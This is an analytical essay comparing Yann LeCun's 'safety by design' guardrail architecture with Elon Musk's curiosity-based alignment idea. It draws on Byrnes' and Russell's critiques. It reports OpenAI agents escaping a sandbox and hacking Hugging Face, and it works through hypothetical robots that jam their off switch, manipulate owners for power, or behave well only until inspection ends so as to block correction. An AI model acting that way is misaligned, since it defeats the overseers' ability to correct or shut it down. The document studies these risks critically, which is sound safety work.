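# Yann LeCun's and Elon Musk's claims that AI alignment can be made easy: the arguments and the evidence

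## What do LeCun and Musk claim about alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Most companies that build the most capable systems treat it as an unsolved research problem. Yann LeCun and Elon Musk, who have each founded an AI company, think it has a fairly simple solution. LeCun's depends on how engineers build the system, while Musk's depends on the system's main goal.

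### Alignment and its two tasks

An owner might tell a household robot to keep the kitchen free of dirty dishes. If the robot throws the dirty plates in the bin, it has followed the instruction, but the owner has lost the plates. The owner meant for the robot to wash the plates, put them back on the shelf, and leave alone the glass in which a guest has put her contact lenses. Nobody thinks of mentioning the contact lenses in advance, so the definition has to cover situations that nobody foresaw.

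The owner's trouble has two sources. One is the task of deciding what the system should want, and "no dirty dishes" was a poor decision. The other is the task of getting the system to want it. Suppose the manufacturer writes a perfect description of a well-kept kitchen, then trains the robot by rewarding it whenever a camera shows an empty sink. The robot may learn to hide plates in a cupboard. Its makers described the right goal and the training produced a different one. ("Want" is shorthand for whatever outcomes a system's behaviour steers toward; the argument does not need the robot to have feelings.)

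### How language models get their behaviour

Both men contrast their proposals with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Musk's own Grok. Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, put the amount at about ten trillion tokens, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, kind or cruel, in the same manner. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, or reward the answers that raters prefer, until it responds like a helpful assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude,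 also trains its models on a written "constitution", which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a set of values and principles for the model to keep in mind during training. Finally, developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that they place before every conversation and can rewrite in minutes without new training.

In this process, the developer supplies text, examples, ratings and instructions, and the model develops a set of tendencies from them. The developer never writes a goal into a separate component that the model has to consult before it acts. In slides from March 2024, LeCun calls the resulting models "not controllable", arguing that they only "mimic behaviors from the training set".

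Musk objects to what developers teach AI models. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, in The News International, quotes him from a video that circulated in February 2026: "One has to be careful with alignment stuff" and "You definitely don't want to teach an AI to lie." On this view, fine-tuning does harm when it trains a model to avoid unpopular truths.

### LeCun's claim

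LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in phone cameras and medical scans (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In November 2025, after about twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, and he founded AMI Labs. The company builds world models, learned components that predict the state of the world that would follow an action. In March 2026 it announced a seed round, a start-up's first major investment, of 1.03 billion dollars. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) ranked AMI Labs among the best-funded contrarian bets in AI.

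The Harvard slides used "AMI" to mean "Advanced Machine Intelligence" two years before the funding round. They list "controllable & safe" among the requirements for such a system, followed by "By design, not by fine-tuning."

LeCun claims that if engineers build an AI that can act only by searching for a plan that meets safety conditions they have written into it, nobody will need to train good conduct into it afterwards. He calls this design objective-driven AI and the safety conditions guardrails, which the slides describe as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". "Ensure" is a strong word, and the slides give no estimate of how often the terms might fail.

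LeCun regards keeping such a machine safe as manageable engineering once someone has built it in the right way, but he does not think building it is easy. In the same slides, he says that the field is "missing something really big" and that house cats still plan better than robots do.

### Musk's claim

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later broke with it. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok models that answer questions on his social network, X. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and some reports now call the business SpaceXAI.

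Musk made his claim in an online talk in July 2023, soon after he started xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest way to build an AI "is actually to make one that is maximally ...", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". In other words, he thinks an AI whose overriding interest is finding out how the universe really works will look after people because they are the most interesting thing in it.

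Philosophers would call curiosity a *final value* in Musk's proposal, because the AI wants knowledge for its own sake. It would keep humans alive only because they are worth studying. The claim therefore depends on the choice of value, and Musk hedges it. In 2023 he called it "my sort of theory" and said the approach was "probably" the safest. By February 2026 he was calling it an "intuition" and the best thing he could come up with.

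In an interview with Tablet magazine at the end of 2026, Musk also said that he wanted developers to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, "which will make a difference", according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). It is hard to see why that would be necessary if curiosity alone were enough to align AI. Perhaps he thinks curiosity would keep people alive and the other values would keep them free, but he has not made that distinction himself.

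LeCun and Musk focus on different tasks. LeCun mostly addresses the second, getting the machine to pursue the chosen objectives. He proposes that engineers put the objectives directly into the machine, so that training cannot replace them with something else. Someone must still work out which objectives to write. Musk mostly addresses the first, choosing what the AI should want, and his answer is truth. He largely leaves open how a developer could get a trained model to want truth above everything else when fine-tuning produces only tendencies.

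They also disagree about safeguards. LeCun's proposal depends entirely on guardrails, by which he means a term inside the planning procedure. Musk, according to The News International's article, does not think that guardrails, in the general sense of restrictions, or kill switches can save humanity. Even allowing for the two meanings, their outlooks differ, since LeCun expects a safe machine to be unable to do certain things, whereas Musk hopes for one that would not want to do them.

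### How much danger each man sees

LeCun told Fortune in the autumn of 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, noted that his fellow prize-winners Hinton and Bengio are both deeply concerned. LeCun's low opinion of current systems is only part of the reason he is not worried. In his 2024 slides, he accepts that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain and adds: "We should welcome that not fear it."

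In July, before the interview, agents built by OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. LeCun blamed the people in charge. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents, "leaky and horribly designed".

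He has a point about the sandboxes, since a better one might well have stopped the break-in. The first half of his remark is harder to accept. ABC Color's *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the incident as cyberattacks on targets that nobody had assigned and that had nothing to do with the task. If Amodei's description is right, the agents were not doing what their developers intended, which is a failure of alignment by the ordinary definition, even if a sound sandbox would have contained it.

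Musk has said the opposite of LeCun for years. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his best-known warning. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier AI development. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 10 to 20 per cent, and that he testified in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, about his fear of a "Terminator outcome". His mood has changed more than his estimate of the risk. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that he still worried but had come round to optimism as a philosophical conclusion, since AI seemed bound to speed up whatever happened. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) notes that he recorded the interview the day before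 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Then, on 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. Within about an hour, Musk had shared the post and written, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

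Musk's endorsement may not mean much. Altman promised to give independent evaluators access to OpenAI's systems, as Amodei had done for Anthropic, but ABC Color noted that Musk made no express promise of that kind. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold newly developed capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. These facts don't show that he was insincere, and the endorsement fits what he has said about the danger for years. The endorsement does show that he does not treat a curious AI as a reason to stop worrying.

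The two men have also argued over how far AI has come. On 22 November 2026 Musk wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that Musk did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence. If Musk is right, the question of what a superintelligence values is already urgent, whereas on LeCun's view it can wait until a different kind of machine exists.

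### What the other laboratories hold, and what hangs on it

The prevailing view at the other frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, is that alignment takes continuing work. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote in July 2023 that nobody had a solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Amodei (2026) was more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. In a passage of his first essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the first essay pointed towards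 the right path, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

Some critics think even this is too optimistic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small, and calls the standard that Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". LeCun and Musk are thus at one end of a range, with Anthropic somewhere in the middle.

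These positions affect how money should be spent on alignment. A laboratory that accepts the majority view pays for long testing before release, monitoring afterwards and researchers who study the insides of models, and it sometimes gives up revenue by holding a model back. If LeCun is right, much of that spending goes into patching a type of system that can never be made safe, and investors would do better to fund a replacement, as AMI Labs' backers have. If Musk is right, the money should go first into accurate training data and training that never rewards a model for a falsehood.

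LeCun and Amodei also disagree about legislation. Amodei wants it, and since 2023 he has warned about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, because a developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. LeCun answered in November 2026 that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that he would stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) printed the accusation alongside Amodei's statement from that July: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Both men have a commercial stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that burden open ones, while LeCun's company is selling an alternative to language models and gains if people lose faith in them. A legislator who believes LeCun has little reason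 to restrict open models or require outside evaluators, beyond ordinary security rules for careless companies, but one who believes Musk's estimate of the danger has strong reason to do so, unless a maximally curious AI is as safe as Musk hopes.

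## How would LeCun's objective-driven AI work, and where do its guardrails sit?

LeCun's promise of safety "by design" depends on a design he first set out at length in June 2022, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He did not claim to have originated its ideas, almost all of which other researchers had already formulated in some form, but aimed to combine them into a single machine. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) restated the proposal in lecture notes, and LeCun has kept presenting it in talks.

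In the 2022 paper, LeCun distinguishes four ways to give an agent its behaviour. Engineers can program a response for each situation, train the agent to copy an expert, have it infer experts' objective by watching them, or write down an objective and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. He prefers a written objective to programmed responses because engineers then have to describe only the outcome and the agent can adapt when conditions change. For example, if someone moves a chair, a robot with a fixed routine for clearing a table fails, but a robot that searches for any acceptable way to clear the table can go round the chair.

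### The six modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules. To see what each does, take a household robot that has to carry dirty plates to the sink while people move about the kitchen.

The perception module turns camera images and other signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. This estimate, called a "representation", is a list of numbers that should include what matters for the task, such as the positions of the plates and the people, and leave out the rest.

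The world model predicts the state that would follow an action. If the robot swings its arm to the left, for example, the model predicts where the plate and the guest will be a second later. LeCun thinks learning such a model is arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. His own design for it is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, which predicts representations instead of pixels so that it can leave out irrelevant detail. A driver has to anticipate the car ahead but not the movement of each leaf beside the road, and a system that tried to predict every leaf would waste most of its effort. During training, an encoder turns two successive pieces of video into representations, and a predictor learns to infer the later one from the earlier one. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same representation, a failure researchers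 call collapse. To prevent it, the training also pushes each representation to carry as much information about its video as possible.

A guardrail can score only what the representation contains, so the choice of what to leave out matters for safety. If the encoder drops the contact lenses in the guest's glass as a detail, no rule about other people's belongings will protect them, however well written.

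The cost module gives every state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort", so lower is better. The number is a sum, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC, the intrinsic cost, is a fixed formula that engineers write and training cannot alter. LeCun insists on this because he thinks an agent with a changeable intrinsic cost might drift towards bad behaviour. The guardrails sit in the intrinsic cost, which covers "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an early summary of the design.

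TC, the trainable cost or critic, is a network that learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. A plate at the edge of a counter is still intact, but the critic can learn that breakages tend to follow and give that state a bad score early. Dawid and LeCun add that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. On that account, the hard-wired part holds basic needs such as avoiding pain, while training can change the part that holds much of what people would call decent conduct.

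The short-term memory supplies the critic's training examples by storing past states with their times and intrinsic costs. The critic retrieves the state at a past time τ and the intrinsic cost slightly later, at τ + δ, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared error (IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ))².

The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost.

The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of someone who needs to drive in a nail but has no hammer. Perception should then look for heavy, solid objects, and the cost module should score how easily the agent can reach and wield them. The configurator also sets the weights in the intrinsic cost, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, which has one term for each drive. Changing these weights lets the agent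 concentrate on different things at different times. How to build and train a configurator was still an open question when Meta AI published its summary. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, slides from an April 2022 talk, LeCun put a question mark after the module's name.

### The planning calculation

The planning problem can now be written in a few lines. Let x be the sensor readings, s a state and a an action, with a subscript for the time step. This version separates the task from the guardrails, as LeCun's Harvard slides do, and takes its weights from the 2022 paper.

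1. The perception module encodes the observation as a starting state: s₀ = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes actions a₀, a₁, and so on, up to a planning horizon of T steps.
3. The world model predicts each state from the one before: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module scores the whole sequence: F = Task(s_T) + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ(sₜ), with t running from 1 to T. Task measures how far the final state is from the goal. Each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost, and wᵢ is its weight.
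5. The actor alters the actions so as to lower F, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it finds no better sequence.
6. The robot performs only the first action, a₀, observes the result, and plans again from the start.

The task cost in step 4 applies only to the end of the plan, while the guardrail costs apply at every predicted step. A route through the guest therefore incurs a guardrail cost even if the robot reaches the sink with every plate intact. Because of step 6, when the guest moves, the next plan starts from her current position, not the one the model predicted.

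LeCun favours gradient-based optimisation for step 5. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a tiny change in each action would raise or lower the total cost. It then nudges all the actions in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. Where choices are discrete, as in a board game, the actor can use tree search or similar methods instead.

Control engineers would recognize this procedure as model-predictive control, and LeCun traces its use of predictive models back to the 1950s. Classically, an engineer writes down the equations of the machine, whereas LeCun's agent learns its world model, mostly from observation. This lets it deal with kitchens and people, for which nobody has equations, but it also means that the safety calculation depends on a learned component.

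An agent can't always predict a single outcome, so LeCun gives the world model an extra input, a latent variable, that represents what the agent does not know. Varying it produces several plausible futures, such as one where a car stops at a junction and one where it doesn't. In the Harvard slides, the planner can minimise either the average cost over these futures or the cost of the worst one. A robot that plans for the worst plausible future would be much safer around people, but it might also refuse to carry a plate across a crowded kitchen.

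Long tasks need planning at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a flight. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal of a lower-level plan, such as going down to the street and finding a taxi, and so on down to smaller movements. He puts guardrails at every level, which is necessary because a plan as abstract as "take a taxi" doesn't include details such as a cyclist beside the kerb.

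LeCun wants the same procedure behind conversation. In a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described a system that would encode the prompt, search for the representation of an answer that gets a good score, and then turn that representation into words. Developers of language models already train something like the scorer, called a reward model, which learns from human ratings to tell good answers from bad ones. LeCun objects that they use it only during training, to shape the language model's tendencies. In his system, the scorer would score each answer before the user saw it.

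The difference between guardrails and fine-tuning is smaller for conversation than for a robot arm, because a scorer for honest or harmless answers would itself be a trained network. Like a fine-tuned model, it would face many cases that its training never covered, so checking every answer against it would help only to the extent that it scored them accurately.

### The fast mode

Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore gives it a quicker way of acting, which he calls Mode-1, and he calls planning Mode-2. The names follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between automatic and deliberate thought. The difference is like that between an experienced driver, who can talk to a passenger while driving, and a learner, who usually can't.

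In the fast mode, a policy (a network that goes straight from a state to an action) replaces the search, computing a₀ = A(s₀). The agent first finds the best actions by planning, and training then adjusts the policy to bring its output closer to the planner's choice. After enough practice, the robot can carry plates without planning each trip.

The fast mode uses neither the world model nor the cost module to choose an action. The guardrails have influenced the policy, since it copied a planner that took account of them, but they don't check its actions before the arm carries them out. A policy that has imitated a careful planner on ten thousand trips across the kitchen will probably be careful on the next ordinary trip. On a trip unlike any of those, it is extrapolating from examples, which is LeCun's objection to fine-tuned language models.

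An engineer could fix this by having the policy only suggest a first draft for the planner to improve, a use LeCun also describes, or by running each fast action through a quick guardrail check. Either fix would lose some of the speed that is the reason for having a fast mode. Without one, safety depends heavily on the agent detecting an unfamiliar situation and switching to planning in time. The slogan "by design, not by fine-tuning" therefore fits Mode-2 much better than Mode-1.

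### Penalties and constraints

Even in Mode-2, "guardrail" can mean either a weighted penalty or a hard constraint. The planner adds a weighted penalty to its other costs, so it may still choose a plan that incurs the penalty. A hard constraint rules out a plan before the planner compares it with the others.

An invented example shows how much this matters. The kitchen robot has two ways to reach the sink. Plan A takes 60 seconds, with a 2% risk of colliding with someone. Plan B takes 90 seconds, with a 0.1% risk. Each second takes one point off a plan's score. The guardrail is either a penalty per unit of risk, where one unit is a certain collision, or a 0.5% limit on the risk.

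| Guardrail | Plan A | Plan B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 90 + 1 = 91 | A |
| Penalty of 2,000 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 90 + 2 = 92 | B |
| Limit of 0.5% | over the limit | 90 | B |
| Penalty of 2,000, but the world model wrongly predicts 0.4% for A | 60 + 8 = 68 | 90 + 2 = 92 | A |
| Limit of 0.5%, with the same wrong prediction | 60 | 90 | A |

A penalty sets how much time the robot must save to accept a given increase in collision risk. At a weight of 1,000, it will accept one more percentage point of risk to save anything over ten seconds, so it chooses plan A. It switches to the safer plan once the weight passes about 1,579. That threshold depends on the two plans being compared, so general reasoning about kitchens wouldn't reveal it. If the safe detour were longer, for instance, the risky route would become attractive again. With a hard limit, the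 robot rejects any plan with a collision risk above 0.5%, however much time it would save.

Almost every movement around people carries some risk, so a limit of zero is unusable and someone has to pick a figure. Someone also has to decide what the robot does when no plan meets the limit. Standing still is reasonable in a kitchen but not for a car in the fast lane. Limiting the risk of each plan also doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that took a 0.5% risk of collision on each of a hundred trips would have about a 39% chance of at least one collision.

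The last two rows of the table matter more for LeCun's claim than the choice between penalty and limit. In those rows, the world model underestimates the risk of plan A, so both guardrails allow it even though they work as designed. On those figures, the planner would choose B only if the penalty were above 10,000, which would make the robot very cautious wherever its predictions were right. Worst-case planning could help if the model represented its own uncertainty about plan A, but it does nothing when the model is confidently wrong. Search also tends to find such errors, because plans whose danger the model underestimates score better than they should.

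LeCun has acknowledged this problem, telling Fridman that a planner can go wrong if its objective doesn't reflect what its designers want or if its world model is inaccurate. His Harvard slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, with a note about preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. That is in tension with his description, in the same talk, of guardrails as terms that "ensure" safety.

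### Which kind LeCun proposes

LeCun's equations represent drives and guardrails as penalties. In the 2022 paper, every drive is a term in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on another. The Harvard slides keep this form, with a planner that minimises guardrail costs and a task cost together.

LeCun's wording often suggests hard constraints. In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, he proposed building AI that could act only towards the objectives people gave it, "subject to guardrails", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*. In optimisation, "subject to" is the standard phrase for introducing a hard constraint. He also writes in the Harvard slides that such systems "must satisfy objectives" and that guardrails can make them "safe by construction".

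LeCun may not see much difference between a hard constraint and a cost. His 2022 paper treats constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation as more or less the same thing, and mathematically they can be, since a hard constraint is a penalty of zero inside the limit and infinity outside it. But gradient search needs a slope to follow, and that penalty doesn't provide one. Engineers who want to keep the gradients would probably use a steep but finite penalty, which would let the system break the rule if it gained enough elsewhere. LeCun's design also permits search methods that discard forbidden plans, which would make the limit a true one. He doesn't say which approach he would choose for a rule like "don't run people over", and that is a large omission from a claim about safety.

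LeCun also leaves unclear whether the guardrails' weights can change. He calls the intrinsic terms immutable but lets the configurator set how much each one counts. If the configurator set a guardrail's weight to zero, the term would remain unchanged but have no effect. Fixing the guardrails' weights and leaving the others adjustable would solve this. LeCun may have had this in mind when he separated guardrails from the task objective in 2024, but he gave no rule for weighing one against the other.

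It is unclear how much of the cost function engineers would write. Dawid and LeCun contrast the design with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, because in LeCun's design the cost function is known. But in 2022 LeCun said a learned cost function was one of the ways his design differs from classical control, and "Learning Cost Modules" is also on his 2024 list of open problems. These descriptions can both be true if the cost function has a fixed part and a trained part. In that case, the promise that training can't erode guardrails applies only to those in the fixed part.

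### The guardrails he names, and his comparisons

LeCun's August 2025 post replied to Geoffrey Hinton, who had urged researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts towards people. LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported that his examples of guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". Another rule was not to swing an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

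The 2022 paper gives a longer list of drives for the intrinsic cost. Some would protect the robot by penalizing excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. Others are social and would make human company and praise rewarding, and human pain unpleasant. LeCun also suggests curiosity, so that the agent seeks out varied situations from which its world model can learn. Musk would make curiosity an AI's main aim, whereas here it is one term among many.

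Some of these guardrails would be much harder to write than others. A sensor can measure heat or battery charge directly. "Don't run people over" requires reliably detecting people and predicting where they will walk, which is difficult but familiar engineering. Nobody has a formula for empathy, or for submission to humans, who give contradictory orders. Most objections to the intrinsic cost start with terms like these.

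LeCun most often supports the idea by comparing it to the instincts that evolution has hard-wired into animals, including parents' instinct to protect their young. The comparison is reasonable, but animal drives behave like penalties that other motives can outweigh. People go on hunger strike, for example, and parents sometimes abandon their children.

He also compares guardrails with laws. On how to solve the alignment problem, he writes in the Harvard slides that we already design objectives "for human and superhuman entities", presumably meaning companies and states in the latter case, and that this is called law making. Laws do restrain companies, but they rely on courts, inspectors and frequent amendment because companies employ people to find the gaps. A guardrail that nobody can modify could not be amended to close such gaps.

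LeCun's third comparison, made in interviews, is with jet engines. Engineers made them extremely reliable by refining them over decades, and nobody demanded a proof of safety before the first one ran. This matches his other answer to the alignment question in the slides, trial and error in sandboxes. The approach works if early failures are small enough to learn from. LeCun expects they will be, because he thinks AI will reach the level of a cat and then a dog before it reaches ours. The comparison is much less reassuring to someone who expects a sudden jump in ability.

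### What LeCun's account predicts

LeCun's account yields four predictions that evidence can support or undermine.

1. Objective-driven systems will keep to their guardrails without fine-tuning, even in unfamiliar situations. The reason is that they work out the consequences of an action at the moment of choosing it. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, describe planning of this kind as the way people handle situations they have never faced before. The prediction holds only if the world model is accurate enough in those situations and the guardrail says what its designers meant, so a planner that broke its guardrails for either reason would count against it.

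2. Fine-tuned language models will stay unreliable. LeCun told Fridman that training might cover 80% of what people ask, but that the remainder is too varied for any training set. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he again contrasted safety by design with the fine-tuning of language models. If such models became steadily more dependable on requests far from their training, he would be wrong.

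3. No drive to dominate will appear unless someone builds it in. LeCun thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, reported his view that evolution hard-wired both tendencies into humans. The prediction covers any AI, including language models. It needs careful reading, because a system might seek control merely as a means to some other goal. It would then have no drive to dominate in LeCun's sense, and the people it controlled would hardly care about the distinction.

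4. Language models will stall short of human-level ability. LeCun has since said that they are useful tools and a dead end only for someone who wants human-level AI or superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He makes the prediction harder to score by confining it to "pure" language models. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure, though he regards this as a very primitive form of the search he wants. If a system of that type reached human level, LeCun could claim that search had done the work, and his critics could reply that the language model had supplied nearly everything the search had to choose from.

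## Can the guardrails be written so that a capable planner respects their purpose?

A perfect world model would remove the errors that led the kitchen robot to choose its risky route, but the robot would still protect only what its cost function described. Engineers would have to write that function so that people would accept every plan it gave a low score, including plans nobody had imagined. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on the motives of brain-like AI, thinks nobody yet knows how to do that for LeCun's machine. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture could lead to a controllable and kind AI. He says the unsolved part is the intrinsic cost, the fixed formula for the agent's drives, which LeCun described in a few sentences without pseudocode.

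### Drives that give a machine reasons to resist

Byrnes begins with three drives that LeCun named in 2022: hunger, pain and curiosity. For a robot, hunger means a low battery. If its cost function rises as the battery empties, and its world model predicts that the owner may not recharge it, plans that secure electricity score better. The robot might sweet-talk its owner or arrange to recharge itself without asking. Similarly, a cost function that includes pain favours plans that keep the robot out of reach of people who might damage it, and one that includes curiosity favours plans that free it from people who offer it nothing new.

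This is a case of instrumental convergence, the argument that most goals give an agent reasons to stay running, gain resources and resist changes to its goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known illustration: a robot that only has to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead."

Suppose a robot gets one point for delivering a cup, and there is a 2% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.98 points. If it can jam the switch, losing 0.001 points in time and effort, it can expect 0.999. A planner that maximises its score will therefore jam the switch, even if it has no fear of death. In general, it will do so whenever p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of being switched off, V is the value of finishing the job and c is the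 number of points lost by interfering.

The calculation applies only if the robot's world model represents the switch and the person near it, its plans reach far enough ahead to include a switch-off, and it can interfere. A machine that moves plates and plans two seconds ahead meets none of these conditions. But LeCun wants agents that can plan a trip from New York to Paris, which requires looking hours ahead and predicting what other people will decide.

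A guardrail against jamming the switch could be a penalty or a ban. With a penalty w, the robot interferes only if p × V is greater than c + w, so a penalty of 0.05 is enough while it is fetching one cup. If a switch-off would stop it from delivering a hundred cups, interfering is worth two points and that penalty is too small. A hard ban avoids this problem, but someone has to define what it covers. A ban on jamming would still let the robot avoid being switched off by using a corridor its owner never visits or delivering the coffee before she wakes. Banning every plan that lowers the chance of a switch-off would also forbid good service, because satisfied owners seldom switch the robot off.

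LeCun could drop the three drives, and he would lose little by dropping two of them. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock by a fixed routine, and a limit in the motor controller can protect a joint. Curiosity is harder to drop because it gives the world model varied experience, and Byrnes suspects the machine would not work without it. He adds that useful tasks, such as designing a better solar cell, cause the same problem. This seems to me the stronger half of his objection, because it would apply even to a machine with no animal drives.

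Another reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, so perhaps developers only need to treat their machines well. Byrnes answers that most people also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath feels hunger, pain and curiosity but lacks these social drives, and may cooperate only until the situation changes.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

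LeCun gave his main answer to such fears in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two arrived together in human evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among social primates intelligence helped individuals gain rank. AI has not gone through natural selection, so they concluded that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

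That is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to seek power just because it is intelligent, but it doesn't answer the point about the coffee robot, which has no survival instinct either. Russell's argument also starts from Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence can serve any goal.

Russell told LeCun as much in a Facebook discussion that year. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee, a person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables the person. The robot's best strategy is to press the button. LeCun replied that the robot would no longer have this motive once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and that a competent one would keep a way to add terms when the machine did something unforeseen. A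 commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a post about the 2022 design, concluded from the exchange that LeCun thinks less about giving a machine the right values than about safeguards that let people recover when it behaves badly.

The point about delivered coffee holds for errands but not for the design LeCun published three years later, in which the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost "over the long run". That goal is never finished, because the battery will need charging again and there is always something new to explore. An engineer could make the machine safer by restricting it to short tasks with a clear end, but that would rule out many of the jobs people want autonomous machines to do.

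His remark about adding terms also seems to conflict with the 2022 paper, in which the intrinsic cost must be open neither to learning "nor to external modifications". Perhaps he means that the machine and outsiders must not be able to alter the cost, but its makers may revise it between versions. Suppose the makers notice that the robot pesters guests for company, and decide to weaken its drive for company. The robot evaluates every future with its current cost function, which scores a future with less company as worse. Plans that delay the revision therefore score better, and one such plan might be to leave the guests alone until the makers finish inspecting the robot.

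Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine then has evidence that it is doing something wrong, and so a reason to stop. An agent that treats its intrinsic cost as an exact and final statement of its goal has no such reason, because it can't learn anything about that goal from a person reaching for the switch.

### A frozen judge of good conduct

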